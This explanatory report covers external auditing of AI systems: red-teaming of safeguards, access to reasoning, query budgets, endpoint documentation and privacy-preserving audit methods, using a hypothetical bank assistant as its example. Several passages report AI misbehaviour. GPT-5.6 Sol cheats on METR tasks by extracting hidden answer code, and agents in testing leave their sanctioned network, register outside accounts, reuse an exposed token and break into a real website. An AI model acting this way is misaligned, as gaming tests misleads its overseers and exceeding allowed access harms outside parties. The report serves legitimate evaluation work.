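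UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product or its policy enforcement, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because some weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured it, and these let harmful material pass without any moderation check.

Anthropic gave similar access to UK AISI and to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had versions of the system ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one layer of defence after another. They also saw the filters' scores in real time, so they knew when a failed attempt had come close.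 One of their discoveries led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

Both companies wrote these accounts themselves, though UK AISI confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. No second team tried the same job without the extra access, so how much it helped is unknown. The access also makes attacks look easier than they would be for an outsider. OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have had it, and that by the end of the work, anyone developing an attack that beat the full system would have triggered many warnings. An auditor should therefore repeat any successful attack with every safeguard on, including the bans, before reporting what an outsider could do.

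Results from a helpful-only model also need careful interpretation, because it is not the model customers use and the training that removed its refusals may have changed its abilities too. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for one version as close as possible to the deployed configuration, with its tools and safeguards, and another without filters or safety training. It also discloses which configurations it had for each test.

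Access of this kind is spreading. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) dates the agreements to May 5, 2026, and reports that developers may provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, which sounds optional.

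### Reading the reasoning

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that several organizations received raw chains of thought before the launch of GPT-5, so they could identify scheming or deliberate underperformance that the answers alone might not reveal. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating.

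Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final checkpoint, a version it calls "railfree", and the raw chain of thought. METR estimates the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

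METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. If the endpoint it queried had returned only final answers, METR would probably have missed much of the cheating and might have published a figure more than twenty times the lowest one.

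METR has also had access to raw reasoning from other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

### Tools that reach the real world

An agent can have flaws that exist only in the combination of a model and its tools, and an endpoint that exposes only the model would not reveal them. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. When CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time and could give an attacker control of the computer the agent was using.

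For most tests, the agent doesn't need live tools. With recorded tools, the endpoint plays back saved results, so every run gets the same mortgage rates, for example. If the agent makes a call that has no recorded result, the endpoint should return a clear error and must not fall back on the live service. Simulated tools let the agent act freely on invented accounts and websites. Live tools are the most realistic, but two incidents in July 2026 showed how they can go wrong.

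UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some filters disabled to see what they could do for an attacker. In one such test, agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. OpenAI (2026) reports 19 events in which agents went beyond that network, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another agent had left exposed. The instructions named the systems that were off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

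In the other incident, the testing company Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An invented target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

The endpoint can enforce limits on an agent's network access better than the prompt can. When an auditor requests live tools, the endpoint should require a list of permitted addresses and block all others at the network level. It should also revoke the credential automatically if the agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the list.

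### How many queries an audit needs

To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, an auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent queries. For a 1% rate and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000004, or about 9,500. Halving the margin would quadruple the number to 38,000.

The formula assumes independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to be similar. If the auditor asks 950 questions ten times each and the correlation between answers to one question is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 9,500 queries give about as much precision as 2,600 independent ones. Repeating a question is the right way to measure how often the system gets that question wrong, but to estimate a rate across all customers, the auditor should ask many different questions.

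Some failures should almost never happen, such as BankGPT revealing one customer's account details to another. To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs enough queries that a system at exactly that rate would be unlikely to pass:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives about 30,000 queries with no failures. The test is harsh on the company, because a system that fails once in 100,000 queries, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000. A plan with 47,500 queries can allow one failure and give the same assurance, while reducing that system's chance of failing the test to about 8%. The auditor and the company should choose the plan before the test starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the auditor adds queries only after seeing a failure.

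The bank's quota might look like this, assuming an ordinary account with a limit of 1,000 requests a day:

| Purpose | Queries | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness test with two groups | 4,000 | 4 |
| Rate of unsuitable advice, about 1%, to within 0.2 points | 9,500 | 9.5 |
| Account details revealed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers | 30,000 | 30 |
| Trial runs, errors and retries, about 15% | 6,500 | 6.5 |
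| Total | 50,000 | 50 |

The auditor could save some queries by grading the same answers for both kinds of failure, if the same mix of questions suits both.

Fifty days is well over the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. An evaluator with a single week would get 7,000 queries. If none of them produced a failure, the evaluator could claim only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 2,300. At 100 requests a minute, the whole quota would take a little over eight hours.

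Token limits can be more restrictive. An agent might use 200,000 tokens on one task, and at 100,000 tokens a minute, 30,000 such tasks would take six weeks. Anyone negotiating a quota should ask for the daily, per-minute and token limits as well as the total, because these limits can prevent the auditor from using the whole quota in time.

### What log-probabilities save

A sampled answer shows only whether the model failed that time, so auditors need many samples to detect rare failures. If a model fails on a question 1 time in 10,000, an auditor would have to draw about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Log-probabilities can give the model's exact chance of failing on that question, possibly from a single query.

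The saving across many questions depends on how much they differ. If pᵢ is the chance of failure on question i and p is the average,

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Log-probabilities remove the first term on the right, which comes from the random draw, but not the second, which comes from differences between questions. Suppose the average failure probability is 1%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points across questions. The variance then falls from 0.0099 to 0.0004, and the auditor needs about 400 queries instead of 9,500. But if the model always fails on 1% of the questions and never on the others, the random draw contributes nothing to the variance, and the auditor still needs all 9,500.

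The method works best when the failure shows in a short fixed answer, such as "Yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A harmful explanation can be worded in too many ways for an auditor to add up all their probabilities. If the model reasons before it answers, the log-probabilities apply only to that chain of thought, so the auditor still has to sample several. Live sampling settings may also exclude very unlikely tokens, in which case customers would never see an answer to which the model gives a small probability. Returning scores for only a fixed list of tokens, as in the sample request, is enough for these tests and limits what the scores can leak about the model.

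### Who can read the auditor's questions

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) observes that research on outside access has mostly focused on protecting companies' secrets, and that people often overlook evaluators' own need for privacy and security. On an ordinary endpoint, an engineer investigating slow replies may open the auditor's requests. Staff who review possible abuse may open them too, because their software flags questions about weapons.

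To protect its tests, SecureBio prohibits companies from training on them, keeps the solutions to its private tests secret, and reports only overall statistics so that developers can't work on individual tasks. It also holds some tasks back to check for leaks, but even these reach the developer's servers when SecureBio runs them on a hosted model.

Separate credentials let the endpoint keep the auditor's requests out of training data and routine abuse reviews and store them in a separate log, encrypted with a key that only the auditor has. The company keeps a cryptographic commitment to each record so it can later prove that nobody altered the log. OpenAI says it has offered evaluators zero data retention "where needed", which protects confidentiality further but leaves the auditor responsible for keeping the evidence.

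Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, and permissions limited to what each person's role requires. The person who runs the bank's fairness test, for instance, doesn't need access to a model without refusals. But with separate credentials, the company can tell whose questions it is answering, so it could give the auditor a better-behaved model than its customers get.

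Encryption in storage does not stop an insider from copying an auditor's question while the server processes it. The server has to decrypt the text for the model, and on ordinary hardware, whoever controls the server can then read it. Preventing that takes a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area that hides the data from the machine's operator. Without one, the auditor depends on the company's promise, and can sensibly ask how many employees have that access and whether the system logs each use.

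The incidents of July 2026 give companies a good reason to monitor what auditors do, especially with the filters off. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles internet access, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions in outside tests. A company could monitor auditors without reading their questions, by automatically tracking their network connections and tool calls and leaving the prompts encrypted. UK AISI's security team discovered its incident by noticing unusual data transfers three days after the test had begun, and contained the activity within about an hour. For a test that uses no tools, such as the bank's fairness test, a company has little reason to monitor anything beyond the number of queries.

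## Documenting endpoints so that results can be interpreted

Every reply from BankGPT's audit endpoint includes labels such as "v41" for the system prompt and "f12" for the filter. These labels mean little to an auditor until the bank explains what instructions v41 contains and what f12 blocks. The bank therefore needs to write a dated entry for the endpoint, covering everything that could change an answer.

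Endpoint documentation needs to cover more than the model's name, because the system around the model can change while the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". One of their examples is a change in routing that affects only some users or certain times of day.

### A sample entry for BankGPT

The left column works as a checklist for any endpoint.

| What to document | Entry for BankGPT's audit endpoint |
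|---|---|
| Version and contact | Version 7 of this entry, valid from November 9, 2026. The serving team answers questions within one working day. |
| Snapshot | bankgpt-2026-11-03, which the bank fine-tuned from the provider's version of August 18 |
| Routing | Every request goes to this snapshot. When its servers are full, the endpoint returns an error and does not switch to another model. |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit format BF16; two GPUs of the same type for each copy of the model; batch size varies with load |
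| System prompt | v41, full text attached. The software adds the date and the customer's region. |
| Filters | f12 checks answers for unsuitable advice. Default: report-only. It catches 80% of unsuitable answers and flags 3% of suitable ones. The provider's filter for illegal content is always on and returns the code "provider_block". |
| Tools | Catalogue of rates as recorded on November 3; affordability calculator; no internet access |
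| Default settings | Temperature 1.0; medium reasoning effort; at most 600 tokens; cache on |
| Data handling | The bank keeps requests for six months, encrypted with the auditor's key. The provider keeps them for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Neither trains on them. |
| Differences from the public app | In the app, f12 blocks answers. The app also remembers earlier conversations, uses the day's rates, and sends some questions to a smaller model at busy times (4% in October). |
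| Changes and retirement | The bank changes nothing during the audit except in an emergency, which it reports within 24 hours. The endpoint closes on November 30, 2027. |

The bank can't complete this entry alone, because the routing, the precision and one of the filters are on the provider's servers. The bank's contract must therefore require the provider to describe them. If the provider refuses, the bank should enter "unknown", because an auditor could take a missing line to mean that there is no filter.

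Routing matters because a single product name can cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them. Smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. In one test with prompts designed to get around the safeguards on violent content, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.1% of the time and the fast model 5.2%. An auditor who tested only the reasoning model would have learned little about the fast one. METR's evaluation of "GPT-5" covered only the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as Sato of METR confirmed on the forum LessWrong after the report came out. Sato agreed that it would be good to specify this.

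Default settings can make two correct results differ. OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities at a higher verbosity than the API's "high" setting allowed, so an outsider who repeated them through the API might have got different scores.

The data-handling line should also cover automated checks. OpenAI screened GPT-5's answers for biological and chemical hazards even for API customers with zero data retention, whose answers it did not keep.

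### Why the number format belongs in the entry

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the BF16 number format, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 first and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The number of GPUs and the batch size affect this order. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs.

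Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four open models with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Each model always chose the most likely token, so in theory its answers should have been identical across combinations. For a small reasoning model in the 16-bit format BF16, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. In the 32-bit format FP32, accuracy did not vary. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

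An auditor who sees the score on a small test fall by five points needs to know whether the hardware or the number format has changed. The format can change the output even when the hardware stays the same. In the experiments for *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model running on one GPU repeated its output exactly within each format, but differed between BF16 and another 16-bit format. A software setting for deterministic calculations did not reduce those differences.

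Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many sampled answers and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if there is only one run. Most audits of hosted models will have to rely on averages, because the provider chooses the numerical format. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to lower-precision or weaker models without notice under heavy load, so the entry should also specify what happens then.

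### How a missing filter line reverses a finding

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 questions to BankGPT's November snapshot and finds 100 unsuitable answers. In January, the bank retrains the model, and the auditor finds 60 unsuitable answers to the same questions. The auditor reports that retraining reduced unsuitable answers by 40%.

But the January entry has no filter line, and an engineer had changed the default for f12 from report-only to blocking. The filter catches 80% of unsuitable answers, so the 60 the auditor saw were the 20% it missed. The model had produced about 300 unsuitable answers, three times as many as in November. The filter also replaced about 290 suitable answers with apologies, and the auditor took these apologies as a sign that the model had become more careful.

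Customers are worse off too. The app had f12 set to blocking all along, so about 20 of the 100 unsuitable answers would have reached customers in November, compared with 60 in January.

The auditor needs the filter's error rate as well as its setting. If f12 caught only 40% of unsuitable answers, the January model would have produced about 100 of them, and retraining would have changed nothing.

Published safety results have the same problem. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's statement that it had not detected a meaningful uplift for malicious actors from its Llama 3.1 405B model. Meta did not say whether it had tested the model with or without safeguards. In another Meta study, models described as having no guardrails still refused some requests.

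Bowen and colleagues also tested several models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge of hazardous chemistry, scoring 70–75% on multiple-choice questions. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. The two models would look equally risky from their knowledge scores alone, but their compliance rates don't show how much o1 could reveal if someone got past its safeguards.

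### What cards and data sheets are for

Many companies already publish documents about their models. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A data sheet describes a dataset, including where the data came from, how people collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as its filters and safety tests.

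These documents help an auditor decide what to test. If a data sheet shows that BankGPT's training transcripts came mostly from salaried customers, the auditor should include more questions from self-employed customers. But a model card usually describes a family of models at release, while an auditor needs to know what one endpoint was running on a particular day.

According to the GPT-5 card, dated August 7, 2025, the router was learning continuously from users' behaviour, so it may have made different choices a month later. The card's error rates for the biological safeguards come from tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which used the same filter models.

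A model's name can stay the same when the model behind it changes. OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026 without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the snapshot behind the name "chat-latest" on November 24 and will continue to update it regularly. An audit report that gives only the name "chat-latest" therefore doesn't identify which model the auditor tested.

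Cards also outlast the endpoints they describe. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. After that, people will still be able to read the snapshot's card, but ordinary customers won't be able to repeat its tests. OpenAI lists models as active, deprecated or shut down, with the dates of the notice and the shutdown, and the bank could use the same format. But OpenAI gave six months' notice for one image model, so an auditor who plans to repeat a test after a year should ask for a longer guarantee.

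The bank should give each revised entry a new number and keep the old ones. An audit report can then state that its findings apply to version 7 and list the changes that would require a new test. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommends keeping records while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. The commenters it cites suggested periods of three years and of at least seven. An entry contains no customer data and takes up almost no space, so the bank could keep it for the life of a 25-year mortgage.

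### Giving the same fact with less exposure

Some lines in an entry could reveal secrets, but the company can often give a less sensitive version of them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. They combine these with model access and time to form three access levels. The examples below follow their scheme.

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
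|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | List of filters and their purpose | Error rates | Direct access to the filters |
| Training data | Topics that the developers excluded | Share of the data on sensitive topics | Full breakdown and controlled searches |
| Configuration | System prompt and list of tools | Tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the agent |
| The company's own tests | Yes-or-no statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |

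A filter's error rate is usually more useful and safer to disclose than its threshold. The auditor who compared the November and January models needed to know how many unsuitable answers f12 caught. A threshold of 0.55 would not have helped, because the same score can mean different things in different filters. Attackers who can also see scores could use the threshold to reword a request until its score falls just below the limit. From the error rate, they would learn how often the filter fails, but not which wording gets through.

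OpenAI's GPT-5 card takes this approach. GPT-5's biological safeguards were a fast classifier that looked for biology-related content and a slower model that checked whether the content was dangerous. In testing, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related conversations, and the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of difficult examples. If their errors are independent, together they would catch about 80%. The card does not give the thresholds.

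Such figures are useful only if the company also describes the test set. OpenAI reports that about 65% of what the slower model flagged was dangerous. In ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are much rarer, the share would probably be far lower. An auditor who wants to know how often customers lose a harmless answer should ask what percentage of harmless answers the filter blocks.

An endpoint's replies can reveal details that its documentation omits. BankGPT's sample reply contained a filter score and a "would block" verdict. After a few hundred such replies, an auditor would know that the threshold lies between the highest score that passed and the lowest that did not. If the bank wants to keep the threshold secret, the endpoint should return only the verdict or give the score as a broad range.

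Charnock and colleagues' table lists filter thresholds under substantial disclosure, but their text also mentions them under comprehensive disclosure. A contract should therefore name each item to be disclosed instead of promising "substantial information". Some facts lose their value when stated vaguely. For example, an arbitrary code can identify a model snapshot without revealing anything about the model's design, whereas "a recent version" is too vague to identify it.

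### Written assurances and the GPT-5 evaluation

Some facts, such as that nobody trained a model to hide its reasoning, are hard to demonstrate without opening a company's entire training history. The company can instead give a written assurance that the fact is true, without showing the evidence.

METR relied on such assurances when it evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks in 2025. It estimated that gpt-5-thinking could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 15 minutes. The automated review of the model's reasoning covered 789 test runs. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and operate outside human control.

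These conclusions depended on the model not hiding its abilities and on its reasoning being informative. METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures against deliberate underperformance, so it asked OpenAI about the model's background. The GPT-5 card summarises some of the answers, and the last column shows what they leave open.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI confirmed | What could still be true |
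|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or make the results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | Training had indirectly encouraged the model to hide its reasoning |
| The model was unlikely to be much better at underperforming or sabotaging research than earlier ones | The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor | The model had an unexpected ability that nobody had tested |
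| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the main results, and no known technique or internal tool drastically improved performance | A technique improved performance moderately, or nobody had looked for contrary evidence |

METR could judge how much words such as "known", "direct" and "drastically" weakened each answer, but the public can't, because it has only a summary. According to Sato, METR removed the checklist's exact wording from its published report, and none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

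METR wrote that the answers still increased its confidence that the measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Answering specific questions makes a company check its facts, and can reveal an honest misunderstanding, such as an evaluator using settings that make the model perform badly. An assurance gives much less protection against a company that is willing to lie. Brundage and colleagues say that at the lowest of their four levels of audit assurance, auditors take company statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves.

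A company's assurances can also be sincere but wrong, because they cannot cover problems the company has not noticed. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to an earlier questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, but warned that later models might appear to behave well only because they had learned to evade monitoring. OpenAI could then truthfully report that it had seen no problems. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

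An assurance is easier to check and harder to evade when it is specific. For example, the bank could write: "From November 9 to December 4, no filter blocked or changed a reply on the audit endpoint, except where the reply contained the code 'provider_block'." A statement such as "The filters were configured appropriately" is too vague to check. The head of the serving team should sign and date the statement, specify which records the team checked, and promise to correct any mistake found later. The auditor should then identify in the report which conclusions depend on the statement.

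If nobody at the bank will sign, the auditor should ask why. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and the same rule would make sense when a company refuses to give an assurance. However, the bank may have a good reason. For instance, it may be that only the provider can see whether its filter changed a reply, in which case the auditor should ask the provider for the assurance.

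## Giving access to internals and data without handing them over

An auditor who receives only written assurances has to trust the company, while a company that hands over its weights and logs has to trust the auditor to keep them confidential and secure. Several techniques avoid both problems by letting the auditor run computations on the company's models and data without ever holding them. Different techniques suit different questions. BankGPT's auditor might want to know whether the model's internal state contains information about the customer's gender, how often the assistant recommended the riskiest mortgage in real conversations, and whether any customer's account number is in the training data.

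### Experiments on weights that stay on the server

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access to models their work required. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get access to a suitable model. Those studying what a model can do mostly needed only its answers, sometimes after fine-tuning. Researchers studying how a model works inside needed to read and change its internals.

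Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would offer output scores, control over sampling, stable versions, fine-tuning, and "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. They also list inserting a researcher's own function into the model's computation as a possible kind of access.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, gives researchers remote access to the internals of open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how it works. The researcher writes an experiment with a Python library called NNsight, as if the model were on their own computer. The library records which internal values to read or change, and at which points, and sends these operations to a server that already has the model in memory. The server carries them out while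 the model processes the prompt, and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, three lines of code set three internal values in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also compute gradients and run training loops this way, so BankGPT's auditor could train a probe to predict the customer's gender from the activations.

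Working remotely adds little delay. In tests, the delay was roughly constant across models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. From about 3 billion parameters upwards, the experiment ran faster on NDIF than on a high-performance machine reserved for one researcher. Many users can share one copy of a model because NDIF accepts only lists of operations and applies them without permanently changing the original. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets researchers run any code on a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy.

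NDIF does not host closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt its design while keeping their parameters secret, but a company that did so would have to restrict what leaves the server. Letting users save activations or even weights is harmless when the model is open, but on a closed model, activations combined with output scores would reveal the output layer. Activations are also large. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the activations for one conversation of 1,000 tokens take up about 1.3 GB in a 16-bit format. If the server trains the probe and returns only its accuracy, the auditor gets the answer in a few bytes.

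The interface for fine-tuning can be simpler. The auditor uploads training examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the auditor queries that copy until the company deletes it. The upload can be small, since 128 examples were enough in the tampering experiments on unlearned models.

With either interface, the company can see every prompt and every operation. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the experiment on the right model and returned the real result.

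### Sending code to the data

Auditors can use an API to answer only the questions its designers foresaw. OpenMined notes that if every auditor asks something different, the company has to keep hiring engineers to add endpoints. It compares APIs with the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where a researcher enters a secure building without electronics, works on the data there, and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the researcher's code, runs it, and sends them the results.

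Remote execution lets the auditor do the same without travelling. The bank would load its real log onto a server that runs PySyft, OpenMined's free software, along with a mock log that has the same fields but invented customers. The auditor downloads the mock log and writes a script that counts the men and women in it and how many of each were recommended the riskiest mortgage. Once the script works on the mock log, the auditor submits it. A bank employee reads and approves it, the server runs it on the real log, and the auditor downloads the four resulting numbers.

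The main burden is the time people spend writing and reviewing code. The main technical risk is that the mock log is cleaner than the real one. Suppose the mortgage field is filled in for every mock record but blank in a fifth of the real ones. A script that counts blanks as safe recommendations would give an unsafe rate of 24% when the true rate is 30%. The auditor can guard against this by having the script also count blank and malformed records.

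The auditor still has to trust the bank to run the script on the complete log. If the auditor received the log's Merkle root earlier, the script could recompute the root and report whether it matches. But a dishonest bank employee could fake that line of the output too.

### When an answer identifies a customer

Even a count can expose someone. An auditor could ask how many customers in a small town told BankGPT about a debt, then ask the same question but leave out anyone born on March 4, 1961. If the first answer is 41 and the second is 40, the auditor has learned that one customer born on that date told BankGPT about a debt, without seeing a name.

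Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A procedure M satisfies it with a privacy budget of ε if, for any two logs D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With a privacy budget of 1, including one customer can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The auditor can learn very little from seeing 41 instead of 40, because noise could easily have caused the difference.

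For counts, the usual noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale b = 1/ε. This is enough if each customer can change the count by at most 1, so the script should count customers and not conversations. The probability that the noise is larger than t, in either direction, is e^(−t/b). It falls to 5% when

t = b × ln 20 ≈ 3b

With a budget of 1, b is 1, and a single count is within 3 of the true value 95% of the time. For a group of 2,000 customers, an error of 3 is 0.15 percentage points, which hardly matters.

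If the auditor wants 100 counts, broken down by mortgage type, month and topic, the budgets for the counts add up, so a total of 1 leaves 0.01 for each. The scale b becomes 100, and each count is within 300 of the truth 95% of the time. In a group of 2,000, an error of 300 people is 15 percentage points. The gap between men and women in the earlier fairness example was eight points, so the noise could hide it or make it look three times as large.

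An auditor can get more accurate counts from the same budget. If each customer appears in only one of the 100 counts, as in a breakdown by home region, every count can use the full budget. A slightly weaker version of the guarantee, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of a larger leak, would cut the error for 100 overlapping counts from 300 to roughly 100. Choosing a few important counts before the audit starts is the most effective measure.

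Differential privacy is a poor fit for rare failures because the noise it adds is designed to hide small numbers. If BankGPT revealed another customer's account details in 3 out of 30,000 conversations, noise of up to 3 could make the reported count as low as 0 or as high as 6. Differential privacy also can't help auditors investigate a single complaint.

Adding noise to the results an auditor receives works well for comparing large groups. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) proposes auditing social media platforms this way. Platforms decide what to show people partly by using relevance scores, which estimate how much a post or advertisement will interest a particular user. The auditor chooses an item, such as a job advertisement, and an audience whose demographic groups are known. The platform computes each user's score for that item and returns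 a noisy summary for each group. The auditor never sees an individual's score or the formula behind it, but can tell whether the algorithm would steer the job advertisement towards men.

For the fairness measure they studied, Imana and colleagues calculate that protecting privacy in such an audit requires about four times as many people with typical settings, and at most 6.34 times as many. A platform with millions of users can easily supply that many, but the bank may not have enough customers, especially in small groups.

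### How code review becomes a veto

The company has good reason to read an auditor's code before running it, because a script that supposedly computes an average could copy a customer's conversation into the result. But this review also lets the company reject questions it finds awkward. In OpenMined's design, approving the code means agreeing to the question, and no code runs without that approval.

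Suppose BankGPT's auditor submits ten scripts, and the bank approves eight but rejects the two that compare men with women, citing its customers' privacy. The auditor's report will then contain eight accurate results and nothing about discrimination. A reader who doesn't know about the rejected scripts could conclude that the audit found no discrimination because there was none.

The bank could get the same result without rejecting anything. If each review takes three working days and a script needs seven rounds of corrections, the reviews alone take 21 working days, longer than the EU Code's minimum for most evaluations. The bank could also approve every script but set the privacy budget so low that the answers are mostly noise. Because the reviewers see each script before it runs, they also have time to prepare an explanation or fix a problem before anyone measures it.

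The bank has fewer grounds to reject a script if it reviews only what the output could reveal. A script that returns four noisy counts reveals almost nothing about any customer, whatever it shows about the bank. The bank and the auditor could therefore agree on a set of operations, such as counts and averages over at least 100 customers, that the server accepts automatically. For other scripts, the auditor can publish any refusals with the bank's reasons. If a script contains confidential test questions, someone outside the bank would have to review it.

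### Hiding the model and the tests from each other

A secure enclave can keep the company from seeing the auditor's tests while keeping the weights from the auditor. It encrypts everything in its memory with a key that exists only inside the hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an auditor can use one together:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. This gives it only one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
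2. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of each layer. It signs the hashes with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the attestation to include, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
4. The company sends its weights and the auditor sends its tests, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
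5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

The code can also contain secrets, such as how a company runs its model efficiently. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. The other side can't read the hidden code but knows it can't leak anything.

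Early trials used assets that needed no protection. In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI tried the method with GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing the evaluation together and approving it.

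*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the computing costs of a prototype on Amazon's cloud. The prototype's enclaves had no GPU, so the team ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
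| GPU, uncompressed model, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is the ratio between the GPU and the ordinary processor without an enclave. If BankGPT's 50,000 audit queries each produced 300 tokens, one such enclave would take 94 days and cost about $870, while the GPU would take 21 hours and cost $18. The compressed model also scored lower, so an auditor would have measured something different from the original model.

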